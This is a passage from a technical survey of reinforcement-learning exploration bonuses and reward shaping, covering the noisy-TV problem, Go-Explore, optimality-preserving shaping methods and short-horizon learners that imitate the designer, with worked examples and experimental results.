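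Klissarov and colleagues made more progress with a reward based on knowledge of the game. A language model compared pairs of on-screen messages and picked the one that suggested better play, and a second network turned these choices into a reward. This is a shaping reward, although it shrinks when the same message recurs within an episode. Agents trained with both this reward and the task reward reached the deeper levels and found the Oracle in about 30 percent of attempts.

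The game Craftax combines NetHack's dungeons with gathering materials and making tools. The agent earns task rewards for 65 achievements, from making a wooden pickaxe to defeating the monsters on the last of nine floors. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained agents for one billion steps, with ten runs per method. RND and the curiosity module did not improve on PPO, and E3B significantly lowered the reward. PPO with a memory network did best.

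Matthews and colleagues suspect that rewards in Craftax are already frequent enough that a bonus only distracts the agent. This fits the basic achievements, which PPO learned quickly. It doesn't explain why the bonuses failed to help with the harder ones, where none of the agents made progress and rewards were in effect very rare. E3B did change behavior, and agents trained with it were the best at growing and eating a plant, one of the hardest achievements in the game that Craftax extends. But this was worth little compared with the rewards underground.

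*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* repeated part of this experiment in 2026, with five runs per method. As a share of the maximum reward, the results were:

| Method | Without entropy bonus | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.31% | 11.66% |
| PPO with RND | 9.62% | 11.68% |

Keeping the agent's actions random helped, and RND added almost no further benefit. In the same paper's experiments on simplified Atari games, RND performed poorly unless the agent also had the entropy bonus. An experimenter who leaves out the entropy bonus, or gives it to only one of the agents, can therefore easily misjudge what a novelty bonus contributes.

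### Where bonuses help

The large gains came in tasks where the same learner almost always failed without a bonus, such as Montezuma's Revenge, the small dungeon games and the invisible path. Bonuses made little difference on average, and sometimes seriously hurt performance, in tasks where the learner could already find enough reward to learn from through ordinary random actions.

A learner's failure is not enough reason to add a bonus, however, since bonuses also failed on Pitfall! in the Rainbow comparison, on the deeper levels of NetHack and on the harder achievements in Craftax. An agent that keeps entering new rooms in Montezuma's Revenge will come across keys and treasure, but an agent in NetHack can find new things almost anywhere without getting closer to the reward.

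The successful bonuses also measured novelty in a way that suited the task. Counting worked on compact codes but not on hashed images, and lifelong bonuses worked where the valuable features stayed the same between episodes. In tasks that depend on earlier observations, the agent also needed a memory good enough to use what it found. The invisible path met every other condition, but the LSTM gained only three percentage points from E3B.

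## Why do novelty bonuses fail, and which repairs work?

### Noise that the agent cannot learn

Suppose a maze contains a television, and one of the agent's actions switches it to a random picture. An agent that earns a bonus for its own prediction errors may stop exploring and keep switching channels, because it never gets better at predicting the next picture. Researchers usually trace this "noisy-TV problem" to *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), by Burda, Pathak and others.

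Novelty bonuses based on prediction error can fail because the error mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more experience would remove, such as not knowing what is behind a door. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the environment, which more experience doesn't reduce.

The intrinsic curiosity module ignores leaves in the wind because they don't help it predict which action the agent took. But if the agent has a remote control for a television, a sudden random picture is good evidence that it pressed the button, so the module probably doesn't ignore the picture. RND can handle a television with a few channels because their pictures soon become familiar. However, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that a television with endless new pictures could still keep an RND agent watching forever.

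*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a randomly laid out maze where the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time. PPO without a bonus, which gets no reward for watching, scored 0.85. The only bonus that beat it was a version of RND that stores earlier surprises and rewards new ones for being different from them. It scored 0.9, although watching the television still earned the largest bonuses.

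Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), predicts the next observation and how much error to expect from chance alone. Only error beyond that amount earns a bonus. In a grid world with several rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. The noise greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary prediction-error agent visited but hardly affected AMA.

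### Rewarding progress instead of error

A third approach rewards the agent for getting better at predicting. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their version Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). One network predicts the next observation, and a second network estimates how large the first one's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

b = (estimated log error before the update) − (log error now).

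If an update halves the error on a transition, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. On a noisy television, updates soon stop reducing the error, so the bonus falls to about zero.

Hou and colleagues estimate the average earlier error. Keeping the old prediction network and comparing the two errors directly would be simpler, but a single comparison can come out negative even when the agent has learned something. They proved that the resulting bonus is at least proportional to the information gain, which is how much new data reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works, and that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes that the noise follows a simple bell-shaped distribution.

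The first test measured how fast each method's bonus fades, using images of handwritten digits. One image was always followed by the same image, and another by a random one. LPM's bonus for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. AMA's took about 400 steps, and until then it was different for the two images, so an agent using AMA would have favored one of them.

In a continuous version of Mountain Car, the only task rewards were at three randomly chosen points. In the noisy variant, an extra action replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the state space each agent visited.

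| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Curiosity module | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM's lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because there were only five runs and LPM's standard deviation was almost 15 percentage points, but the curiosity module clearly collapsed. LPM's robustness to noise came with lower coverage in the version without noise, where three of the other bonuses in the full comparison covered about 90 percent.

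In a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, LPM visited more positions than the other methods when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when an idle action brought up a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, an episodic bonus based on the distance between states did slightly better. On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM first scored meaningfully within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million.

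### Losing track of the frontier

Even in a world without noise, an agent may fail to return to places it has found but not yet explored. *First return, then explore* (2020) calls this detachment. For example, suppose an agent starts at the entrance of a building with a long wing on each side. It explores the first ten rooms of the west wing, turns east by chance, and stays there until the eastern rooms are familiar. It has already used up the bonuses in the first ten western rooms, so nothing rewards it for walking back through them to the eleventh. By then it may also have forgotten the way.

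The same paper describes a related problem, derailment, in which the agent's exploratory actions prevent it from getting back to a promising place. Suppose the way back takes 100 correct steps and any random action ruins the attempt. An agent that acts randomly 10 percent of the time gets there about once in 38,000 attempts. With 1 percent random actions, it succeeds more than a third of the time but explores very little once it arrives.

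*Go-Explore* (2019) solves both problems by having the agent go back to a state it has already reached before it explores. The agent keeps an archive of interestingly different states and a way to reach each one. It picks a state from the archive, goes back there without taking any random actions, and only then explores. It adds any new states to the archive so that later exploration can start from them.

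In a simulator, returning to an earlier state can be as easy as loading a saved game. A physical robot has to travel there, and if the environment responds randomly, repeating the recorded actions may not lead to the same place. The designer also has to decide which states count as different. If every flicker of a television counts as a new state, the archive fills with useless entries. The paper on detachment and derailment presents them as a hypothesis about why many earlier methods failed, and Go-Explore's approach doesn't show how often either one caused those failures.

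### When the bonus doesn't go away

A novelty bonus can help early in training, but Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) explain in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus that persists may bias the final policy away from the task. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, RND agents tend to seek out danger. Forbes and colleagues treat this behavior, known as "dancing with skulls", as the game's version of the noisy-TV problem.

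The obvious repair is to lower the weight of the bonus over time. Forbes and colleagues tried this on Montezuma's Revenge, reducing the RND bonus steadily until it reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus neared zero and never recovered. The agents apparently still needed the bonus to keep reaching the rewards they had found.

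Reducing the bonus's weight also leaves old bonuses in the agent's value estimates. If past bonuses have made a Q-value too high and each update corrects a tenth of the error, the agent needs about seven more visits to halve the excess. Morere and Ramos (2020) note in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* that these leftovers can make an agent explore too much or oscillate between neighbouring states.

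Their solution is to learn two sets of values, Q from the task reward and U from the bonus, and to choose the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + κU(s, a).

Setting κ to zero switches exploration off at once, because Q never includes the bonus. The designer can also raise κ again if the agent seems stuck. PIES treats a designer's advice in much the same way. Even with separate values, though, the designer still has to decide when to change κ.

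### Letting the agent set the weight

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) introduced EIPO, which automatically adjusts how much the novelty bonus counts relative to the task reward. It trains two policies, one on the task reward alone and one on the task reward plus the bonus. The second must earn at least as much task reward as the first, and EIPO penalizes any shortfall. If the shortfall persists, EIPO raises the penalty, which reduces the bonus's influence. It can lower the penalty when the bonus helps the second policy find more task reward.

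The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each also learns from what the other collects, so the task-only policy can use discoveries that the mixed policy made while exploring. Forbes and colleagues object that EIPO needs extra networks and computation and still doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

EIPO uses one weight for the whole environment at any given time. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a small network to choose a weight for each state. The weight depends on the correlation between the weighted bonus in a state and the task reward that the agent collects afterwards. States where curiosity tends to come before success get a larger weight, up to 2, and the others a smaller one, down to 0.1.

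They added this to the curiosity module and tested it on five MiniGrid tasks, with five runs each. In the four tasks with keys, doors or boxes, the learned weights matched or beat the fixed weights they tried, and learning varied less between runs. In two of these tasks, most of the weights dropped close to the minimum by the end of training, so the bonus faded without a schedule.

In the fifth task, a large empty room with a reward only at the goal, the learned weights brought no clear advantage. Until the agent reaches the goal, every later task reward is zero, so the bonus has nothing to correlate with and the weights stay near their starting value of 1. EIPO probably has a similar limitation, because if neither of the two policies it compares earns any task reward, neither falls short of the other. Both methods can protect an agent from a harmful bonus once it has found some task reward,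 but they can't guide it to the first one.

### What new information is worth

Novelty bonuses did little in NetHack, where an agent can keep finding things that are new, learnable and irrelevant. Noise, forgetting and a badly chosen weight don't explain this result. To account for such failures, Lidayan and colleagues start from how an ideal learner would explore.

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process treats learning itself as a decision problem. The state includes the agent's physical situation, s, and its history, h, which is everything the agent has observed so far. The agent begins with beliefs about which environments are likely and updates them as it observes more. An action can then be worth taking purely for what the agent learns from it.

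Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10 percent chance of offering 150 per step and otherwise offers nothing, and each move between the plants costs 5. With γ = 0.95,

- eating the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420;
- moving to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth about 280;
- checking the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth about 600.

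Many standard learning algorithms choose between fixed policies using their current estimates, without accounting for what they could learn later. Such an algorithm would compare 420 with 280 and stay on the weed. A bonus for visiting the bush would correct this mistake, which is why novelty bonuses can help.

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a situation into two parts. If h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything, then

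- value of opportunity = V*(s, h₀), which is what the physical situation would be worth to an agent with only its initial beliefs;
- value of information = V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀), which is what the agent's observations add.

In the example, a caterpillar on the weed can expect 600 on average. If it already knew about the bush, it could expect about 662, so the knowledge is worth about 62. If it had watched television instead, it would still expect 600.

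A bonus works to the extent that it tracks the value of information or the value of opportunity. Prediction error and visit counts approximate the first, and a reward for approaching the goal approximates the second. Prediction error is a poor approximation when an agent watches a noisy television, which is hard to predict but provides no useful information. Some designers instead penalise surprise. This suits a driverless car, since unpredictable traffic is dangerous, but in a safe environment an agent can avoid the penalty by staring at a blank wall.

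Even a perfect measure of information gain can mislead an agent by this standard, because an environment may have thousands of regularities that the agent could learn and only a few that affect its task. The standard doesn't let a designer calculate the true value of information, which would require solving a much harder problem than the original task. It is more useful for choosing a bonus, when the designer can ask whether the agent would get more reward if it knew what the bonus encourages it to learn.

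### Do the best policies for a bonus explore well?

When a novelty bonus fails in an experiment, the cause may be the learning algorithm rather than the bonus. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, avoid this uncertainty by assuming perfect optimisation. They ask whether the policy that earns the most bonus also gathers the most informative experience.

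One definition of exploration compares policies by the records of experience they produce. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if A's record alone is enough to generate an imitation of B's record that is statistically as close as desired to a real one. The imitation procedure must work in every world the agent might be in, without being told which one it is, but A may collect experience for longer than B. A explores strictly better if B's record can't be used to imitate A's in the same way.

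The main example is a machine with a display of random digits and colours and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent permanently chooses between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play keeps the display running but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes and already knows the random rule behind the display.

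An agent that inspected can imitate the record of an agent that played by generating its own random digits and copying down when the alarm rang. An agent that played can't do the reverse, because the alarm may still ring later however long it has been silent, so the agent can only guess the answer. The paper measures this failure by the deficiency, the smallest error any imitation can achieve in the least favourable world. The deficiency is 0 for inspection and 1/2 for play.

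Viteri and colleagues then worked out which policies earn the most from each kind of reward. Some rewards needed a different small environment, so the numbers show whether a reward can fail but can't be used to rank the failures.

| Reward | Example | Deficiency of the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus, over 64 or more steps | Alarm | 1/2 |
| Surprise at the next observation | Alarm | 1/2 |
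| Empowerment, the agent's influence on what it observes | Alarm | 1/2 |
| Spreading visits evenly over states | Three states | 1/2 |
| DIAYN, behaviours that are easy to tell apart | Five states | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Absolute change in beliefs, γ ≥ 0.9 | Alarm | 0 |
| Absolute change in beliefs, γ ≥ 0.9 | Four bits | 1/2 |
| Information gain, γ ≥ 0.9 | Alarm | 0 |
| Information gain, γ ≥ 0.9 | Four bits | 0 |

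The pseudo-count, surprise and empowerment rewards all favour the running display, although there is nothing to learn from it.

The four-bit example shows that rewarding changes in belief can also fail. The agent can either learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. It starts with 16 equally likely possibilities. Learning all four bits at once changes their probabilities by a total of 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Learning one bit rules out half of the remaining possibilities and doubles the probability of the rest, for a total change of 1. Learning three bits in sequence therefore earns 3 without discounting, so the agent prefers to learn less. Information gain is measured in bits, so it gives a reward of 4 for learning all four and 3 for learning three.

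If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each one a nonzero initial probability, strictly better exploration is also guaranteed to yield more total information gain without discounting. This guarantee doesn't cover the alarm because it has infinitely many possible delays. After a long silence, an agent that never inspected is almost certain that the alarm won't ring, so its total information gain approaches that of one that inspected. With any discounting, inspection yields more information gain because its information comes sooner.

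These results support methods like LPM that try to approximate information gain, but they cover ideal rewards, not the approximations. Viteri and colleagues also built a score that always rises when exploration strictly improves, though no algorithm can compute it in general. Their definition treats all information alike, so an agent that learned every irrelevant fact about its world would satisfy it, even though, by Lidayan and colleagues' account, the agent might have wasted most of its time.

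### A potential over the agent's history

A designer who can't find a perfect bonus can at least try to keep an imperfect one from changing the final policy. Potential-based shaping does this for rewards that depend on the state, but novelty depends on what the agent has already seen. Lidayan and colleagues therefore assign the potential to the agent's whole history:

F = γΦ(history after the step) − Φ(history before the step).

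They first proved that in meta-learning, where an outer training process improves a learning algorithm, shaping rewards of this form never change which learning algorithm is best. They also proved that no other shaping rewards are safe in every environment.

The test used a game with two slot machines, one paying out 10 percent of the time and the other 90 percent, and a budget of ten pulls. The potential was the number of pulls on whichever machine paid out first. Shaping with this potential helped the outer process find good strategies sooner. Using the same number directly as a reward produced agents that kept pulling a machine that had paid once by luck.

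Ordinary reinforcement learning also requires that the potential be bounded and never fall during training. Within an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(history at the end) − Φ(history at the start). A bounded potential that never falls eventually almost stops changing, and from then on no policy can gain more than a tiny amount by raising it. Any policy that is best with the shaping reward must then be nearly best without it.

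In a test with 100 levers, one lever gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, and the potential is the number of different levers tried so far. After 20 levers, pulling a new one gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 21 − 20 = −1.1, while repeating an old one gives 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, so the agent has a reason to try something new. Once it has tried all 100, every pull gives a shaping reward of −10, so the rewarding lever is better than the others by exactly 10. DQN tried more levers with this potential than without it and still settled on the rewarding lever. With a bonus for varied choices, it kept leaving that lever to pull others.

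The constant penalty of −10 also shows why the proof requires all episodes to have the same length. If the agent could end an episode early, it would avoid the remaining penalties. Lidayan and colleagues solve this by adding all the remaining shaping rewards to the last step.

An experiment in Mountain Car compared three ways of using the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs each. When the distance was a plain reward, PPO learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. When it was an ordinary potential, it did no harm but didn't help, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. The third method used a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far, which never falls, as the potential, and PPO learned to reach the goal sooner. This potential contains the designer's knowledge that climbing matters, so the experiment doesn't show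 that a general novelty measure would do as well.

A prediction error goes up and down, so it doesn't meet the condition. Lidayan and colleagues replaced it with two potentials. One is a fixed prediction model's error in the current state, which works as an ordinary potential. The other is the best accuracy that the agent's own model has reached on a fixed set of transitions, which can't keep rising while the agent watches television.

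They tested this on a row of eight states with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end. With a large enough curiosity bonus, the agent learned to watch television. With the two potentials, it reached the reward faster than without any bonus. But they had set the fixed model's errors by hand, at 0 for the starting state, 1 for the next three and 3 for the rest. The resulting potential is higher near the reward, so it also guides the agent toward it.

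The theorem doesn't limit how long the potential takes to settle. With 100 levers it settles quickly, but in a game like NetHack, the number of different states visited could keep rising throughout training.

### Taking the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues had earlier developed potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), a conversion that works within each episode. The agent receives its novelty bonuses as usual, and the program subtracts all of them on the last step, so the episode's total bonus is zero for every policy. PBIM requires episodes that end and a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions.

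The method had worked in grid worlds, but on Montezuma's Revenge it never earned any task reward. The cause is discounting, which forces the program to subtract a larger amount later to cancel an early bonus. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.1 from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires subtracting about 2,300 at the end. In a 2,000-step episode, it requires about 53 million. Penalties of this size overwhelm everything else the agent learns. Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once, but the failure is unsurprising given these penalties.

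Generalized reward matching, a broader form of the method, can subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. The shortest delay tested, a single step, worked best, but it removes each bonus almost as soon as the agent gets it, which leaves little reason to explore. Over ten runs each, both versions scored significantly below plain RND.

Lidayan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to cancelling bonuses at the end of an episode. An agent that has found a new room still knows about it in the next episode, so the information is still useful.

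### Correcting the bonus action by action

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the bonus only where it would alter the agent's choice, rather than cancelling it. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. If an action looks worse than the current policy on the task, ADOPS lowers its bonus just enough that it also looks worse overall. It raises the bonus where necessary for actions that look at least as good on the task, so that they also look at least as good overall.

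For example, suppose the current policy would earn 5 from the task and 2 from bonuses, a total of 7. Another action would earn only 4 from the task, but it brings a bonus of 3 now and 1 later, a total of 8. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus from 3 to slightly under 2, which lowers the total to just below 7. The action keeps most of its bonus, but the agent no longer gains by choosing it over the current policy.

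Unlike PBIM, this doesn't require episodes to end, and the bonus may depend on later actions. But the proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the learner never settles on a policy that a small change would clearly improve. Early in training, the estimates are poor. Before the agent has found any task reward, the differences between them are mostly noise, so the correction could suppress useful exploration. A variant called ADOPES therefore starts with the plain bonus and phases in the correction during training.

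On Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 runs per method, every version of ADOPS scored higher on average than plain RND, but only ADOPES's lead was statistically significant (p = 0.038). Since Forbes and colleagues tested three versions on a single game, this is weak evidence that ADOPS improves on plain RND. The evidence that ADOPS beats the older optimality-preserving methods is much stronger, with p-values below 0.0001 against the fading bonus.

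The experiment also shows how easily the weight of a bonus can confuse such comparisons. The fading bonus had done well early in training, and Forbes and colleagues suspected that this was simply because its weight passed through better values as it fell to zero. To check, they halved the starting weight in ADOPES, and the agent learned faster than in any of their other runs.

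## Why can hand-picked rewards produce imitation of the designer?

An agent can imitate its designer even if the designer never meant to teach it a method. The extra rewards may make the designer's method the best one in training, or the agent may not look far enough ahead to notice a better one. Some rewards depend directly on how closely the agent's choices match the designer's. Training may also end before the agent has tried anything else.

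A small maze helps to tell these causes apart. Two one-way paths lead from the start to an exit worth 1. The designer knows the path that takes 6 steps and passes 5 checkpoints, but has overlooked the other, a 3-step shortcut. With γ = 0.9, the return on the task reward is 0.9² = 0.81 for the shortcut and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for the designer's path.

### Checkpoints that pay too much

Suppose the agent receives an extra reward p the first time it reaches each checkpoint. The five payments arrive at successive steps, so together they are worth

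p × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≈ 4.095p.

In training, the designer's route then returns 0.59 + 4.095p, which exceeds 0.81 when p is above about 0.054. Five auxiliary rewards of that size total 0.27, roughly a quarter of the exit reward. At p = 0.1 the designer's route returns 1.00, and a perfectly trained agent will always take it.

A higher discount factor makes the problem worse, as it did for loops. With γ = 0.99, the two routes differ by only 0.03 in task reward, and any bonus above 0.006 per checkpoint reverses their ranking.

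Rewarding each checkpoint only once prevents the agent from circling, but it doesn't prevent imitation of the designer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone can still change which sequence of actions the agent prefers.

Penalties can do the same. Knox's slide deck *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a grid where the agent loses 1 for every move that does not lead towards the goal and nothing for other moves. The return then counts wrong moves, and the designer decides which moves are wrong. If the designer is mistaken about the way to the goal, the best policy under this reward repeats the mistake. In the maze, a single penalty of more than 0.22 for stepping into the shortcut would be enough to make the best policy avoid it.

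Knox advises designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Few seem to work this way. In a study Knox reports, 83 percent of reinforcement learning experts wrote a reward by ranking states from most to least desirable. Such a ranking could serve as a potential function, but when it is used as a plain reward it accumulates at every step. The experts often reasoned poorly about which behaviour would earn the highest total.

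The usual remedy is to adjust the weight of the extra reward until the agent does well on the task. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, object that this takes a lot of trial and error. In their example, a humanoid robot should walk fast, but a reward for walking like a person may keep it from finding faster gaits that don't look human.

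HEPO adjusts the weight of the task reward automatically. It trains one policy on the designer's reward alone and a second on the sum of the designer's reward and the task reward. The second policy must earn at least as much task reward as the first. HEPO increases the weight when the second policy earns less than the first, and can lower it again when the second policy earns more.

This protects an agent from doing worse than it would with the designer's reward alone, but the maze shows that it doesn't rule out imitation. An agent that learns only from the checkpoints takes the designer's route and earns at most 0.59 on the task. The second policy can take the same route and still meet the requirement. EIPO, the earlier method for weighting novelty bonuses, compares the agent with a policy trained on the task reward alone. If that policy has already found the shortcut, the agent would have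 to earn 0.81.

### A learner that looks only a few steps ahead

Suppose the designer uses potential-based shaping instead. Checkpoint 1 has a potential of 0.1, checkpoint 2 has 0.2, and so on up to 0.5, while every other state has a potential of 0. The complete returns are again 0.81 and 0.59, so the best policy takes the shortcut.

A learner that adds up rewards over only the next k steps may still choose differently. Its total consists of the task reward within those steps, plus γᵏ times the potential of the state it reaches, minus the potential of the state it started from. From the start of the maze, this gives:

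| Steps ahead | Designer's route | Shortcut | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | Designer's route |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0 | Designer's route |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.81 | Shortcut |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.81 | Shortcut |

When the learner looks only one or two steps ahead, the exit is out of range on both paths, so only the designer's potentials can guide its choice. As Müller and Kudenko note, the shaping formula subtracts a state's potential only on the step after the learner reaches that state, so a learner that looks one step ahead doesn't count the subtraction.

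Designers usually shorten the horizon by lowering the discount factor. If the learner uses a lower factor but the shaping formula keeps γ = 0.9, the learner follows the checkpoints whenever its factor is below about 0.37. If the designer also puts the lower factor into the shaping formula, the mismatch disappears, so the policy invariance theorem applies and the shortcut is best again.

Knox distinguishes the task's discount factor from the learning algorithm's, which is usually at most 0.99 even if the task has no discounting. For a robot that acts ten times per second, a factor of 0.99 reduces a reward 69 seconds away to a thousandth of its value. A better method that pays off only after two minutes therefore counts for almost nothing next to a plain reward for a checkpoint a few seconds ahead.

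Designers accept short horizons because long ones are expensive. The amount of experience needed grows with at least the square of the horizon, according to Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that potential-based shaping doesn't remove this cost, because the learner still tries to work out the distant consequences of its actions even when the potential already contains them. Their own method, HuRL, therefore shortens the horizon on purpose. Given the designer's guess h(s) about the value of each state, it trains the agent with

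reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and discount factor λγ.

At λ = 0 the agent considers only the next step and relies on the guess for everything after it. At λ = 1 the guess is not used, and the agent faces the original task. If the checkpoint potentials are used as the guess, the agent in the maze would follow the checkpoints when λ is below about 0.41 and take the shortcut when it is above that.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the effect of the guess with a row of ten states, where the best policy always moves right, past a penalty. They used the values of a short-sighted policy as a bad guess. With λ = 0.5, HuRL did not find the best policy from this guess, though it is guaranteed to as λ approaches 1. They used the values of a policy that moves at random as a good guess. The random policy earned even less from the starting state than the short-sighted one, but its values rose in the same direction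 as the true ones, and HuRL found the best policy with λ at 0.5 or below. A guess's usefulness depends on whether it ranks the states correctly, and a skilled designer with one firm misconception may rank them less accurately than someone with no plan.

HuRL raises λ during training, so the agent starts with the designer's guess and gradually replaces it with its own experience.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

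The loss from a short horizon depends on how wrong the potential is. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, worked this out for a potential that differs from V*, the value function of the best policy, by up to ε. They proved two results:

- a learner that looks one step ahead can lose on the order of γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy;
- a learner that looks k steps ahead loses at most on the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ).

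With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the one-step loss is 0.9. The limit is 0.43 for two steps, 0.14 for five and 0.05 for ten. In the proofs, both expressions have an extra factor of 2.

To prove the one-step result, Sun and colleagues built an environment with two rows of states. Each step has a cost of 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row. The true future cost is 0 from the top row and 1 from the bottom, because the agent can leave the bottom row after one step. Suppose the designer guesses slightly more than 0.5 for the top and slightly less than 0.5 for the bottom. Each guess is off by about 0.5, but their order is wrong. A one-step learner moves to the bottom row and stays there forever, at a total cost of γ/(1 − γ), or 9 for γ = 0.9. A learner that looks two steps ahead takes the bottom row's cost of 1 into account and stays in the top row.

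The k-step limit comes from adding up the possible losses over successive blocks of k steps. Over the first k steps, the learner's plan looks at least as good as the best plan, so any loss must come from errors in the potentials at the end of the two plans. Each potential is wrong by at most ε and discounted by γᵏ, so the loss is at most 2γᵏε. The learner may make the same mistake in every later block, and these losses sum to at most 2γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ).

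These are worst cases, and the actual loss in the maze is zero. The potential is off by 1 at the last state of the shortcut, so the limit on a three-step learner's loss is 5.4, more than the exit is worth. If the potential were within 0.12 of the true value everywhere, even a one-step learner would enter the shortcut, because the true value of its first state is 0.90 and that of the first checkpoint is 0.66. But a designer who has overlooked the shortcut is unlikely to be that accurate about its first state. The largest errors in a hand-made potential are likely to be in places the designer has not thought about, and any better method the designer doesn't know of leads through those places.

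Potentials can also come from a demonstrator's results. If Φ is the value function of the demonstrator's policy, the expected shaped reward for an action measures how much better that action is than the demonstrator's behaviour, assuming the demonstrator takes over afterwards. A one-step learner departs from the demonstrator wherever a single departure would improve the expected return. It cannot discover a method that needs two unusual choices in a row if each alone would be a mistake. Sun and colleagues show that AggreVaTe, an established imitation learning algorithm, is equivalent to this one-step learner. As the learner's horizon lengthens, imitation gradually becomes reinforcement learning.

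Their experiments, with 25 runs per setting, used potentials learned from recordings of an expert program. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum, looking more than one step ahead worked much better than looking only one step ahead. On four tasks with continuous movements, including a hopping and a swimming robot, good results required a horizon of about 20 to 30 percent of the episode, and the one-step learner learned very little. So a short horizon can also leave an agent with a poor copy of the expert, because a potential learned from a few recordings is inaccurate in most of the states a beginner visits.

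### Learning from a human trainer

In some systems, a person watches the agent and rates its actions as they happen. Researchers have deliberately chosen the shortest possible horizon for these systems. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced the best-known example, TAMER. The trainer presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns to predict this feedback for each state and action, then always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't use the task reward, and its discount factor is in effect zero.

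A trainer who approves of a move in Tetris has presumably considered how it affects the rest of the game, so the program can treat the approval as a judgment of that move. The only complication is the trainer's reaction time. In Mountain Car the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can respond, so TAMER spreads the feedback from each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

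Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by giving them feedback. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. A comparable program without a trainer needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. But a genetic algorithm, which hadn't learned anything in its first 500 games, cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the agent to play any better. Knox and Stone expected the teacher's knowledge to limit the agent's performance.

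Because the discount factor is zero, the feedback also has to show the agent how to reach the goal. If the trainer approved only of reaching the goal, a TAMER agent would learn nothing about the steps before it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) tested TAMER on a 10-by-10 grid with different kinds of simulated feedback. TAMER did poorly when the feedback was the plain task reward, while Q-learning did well with it.

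Human ratings can also change as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) criticizes TAMER for assuming they don't. A trainer may praise a move at first and stop once the agent makes it reliably, as Skinner did with his animals. TAMER would then learn to predict less approval for the move, even though it is as good as before.

A longer horizon might let a trainer convey the goal instead of the method, but the first attempts failed. People tend to give more approval than disapproval. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) examined 46 earlier training sessions for Tetris and Mountain Car and found this pattern in 45. An agent can then collect more reward by going in circles than by finishing the task, as the simulated bicycle did. When Knox and Stone used feedback from 19 Mountain Car trainers as an ordinary reward,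 all 19 agents got the worst possible score at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99.

The 2014 experiments solved this by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, without ending the episode, so it could still receive approval after finishing. In a grid world with this change, people could train agents about equally well at every discount factor below 1.

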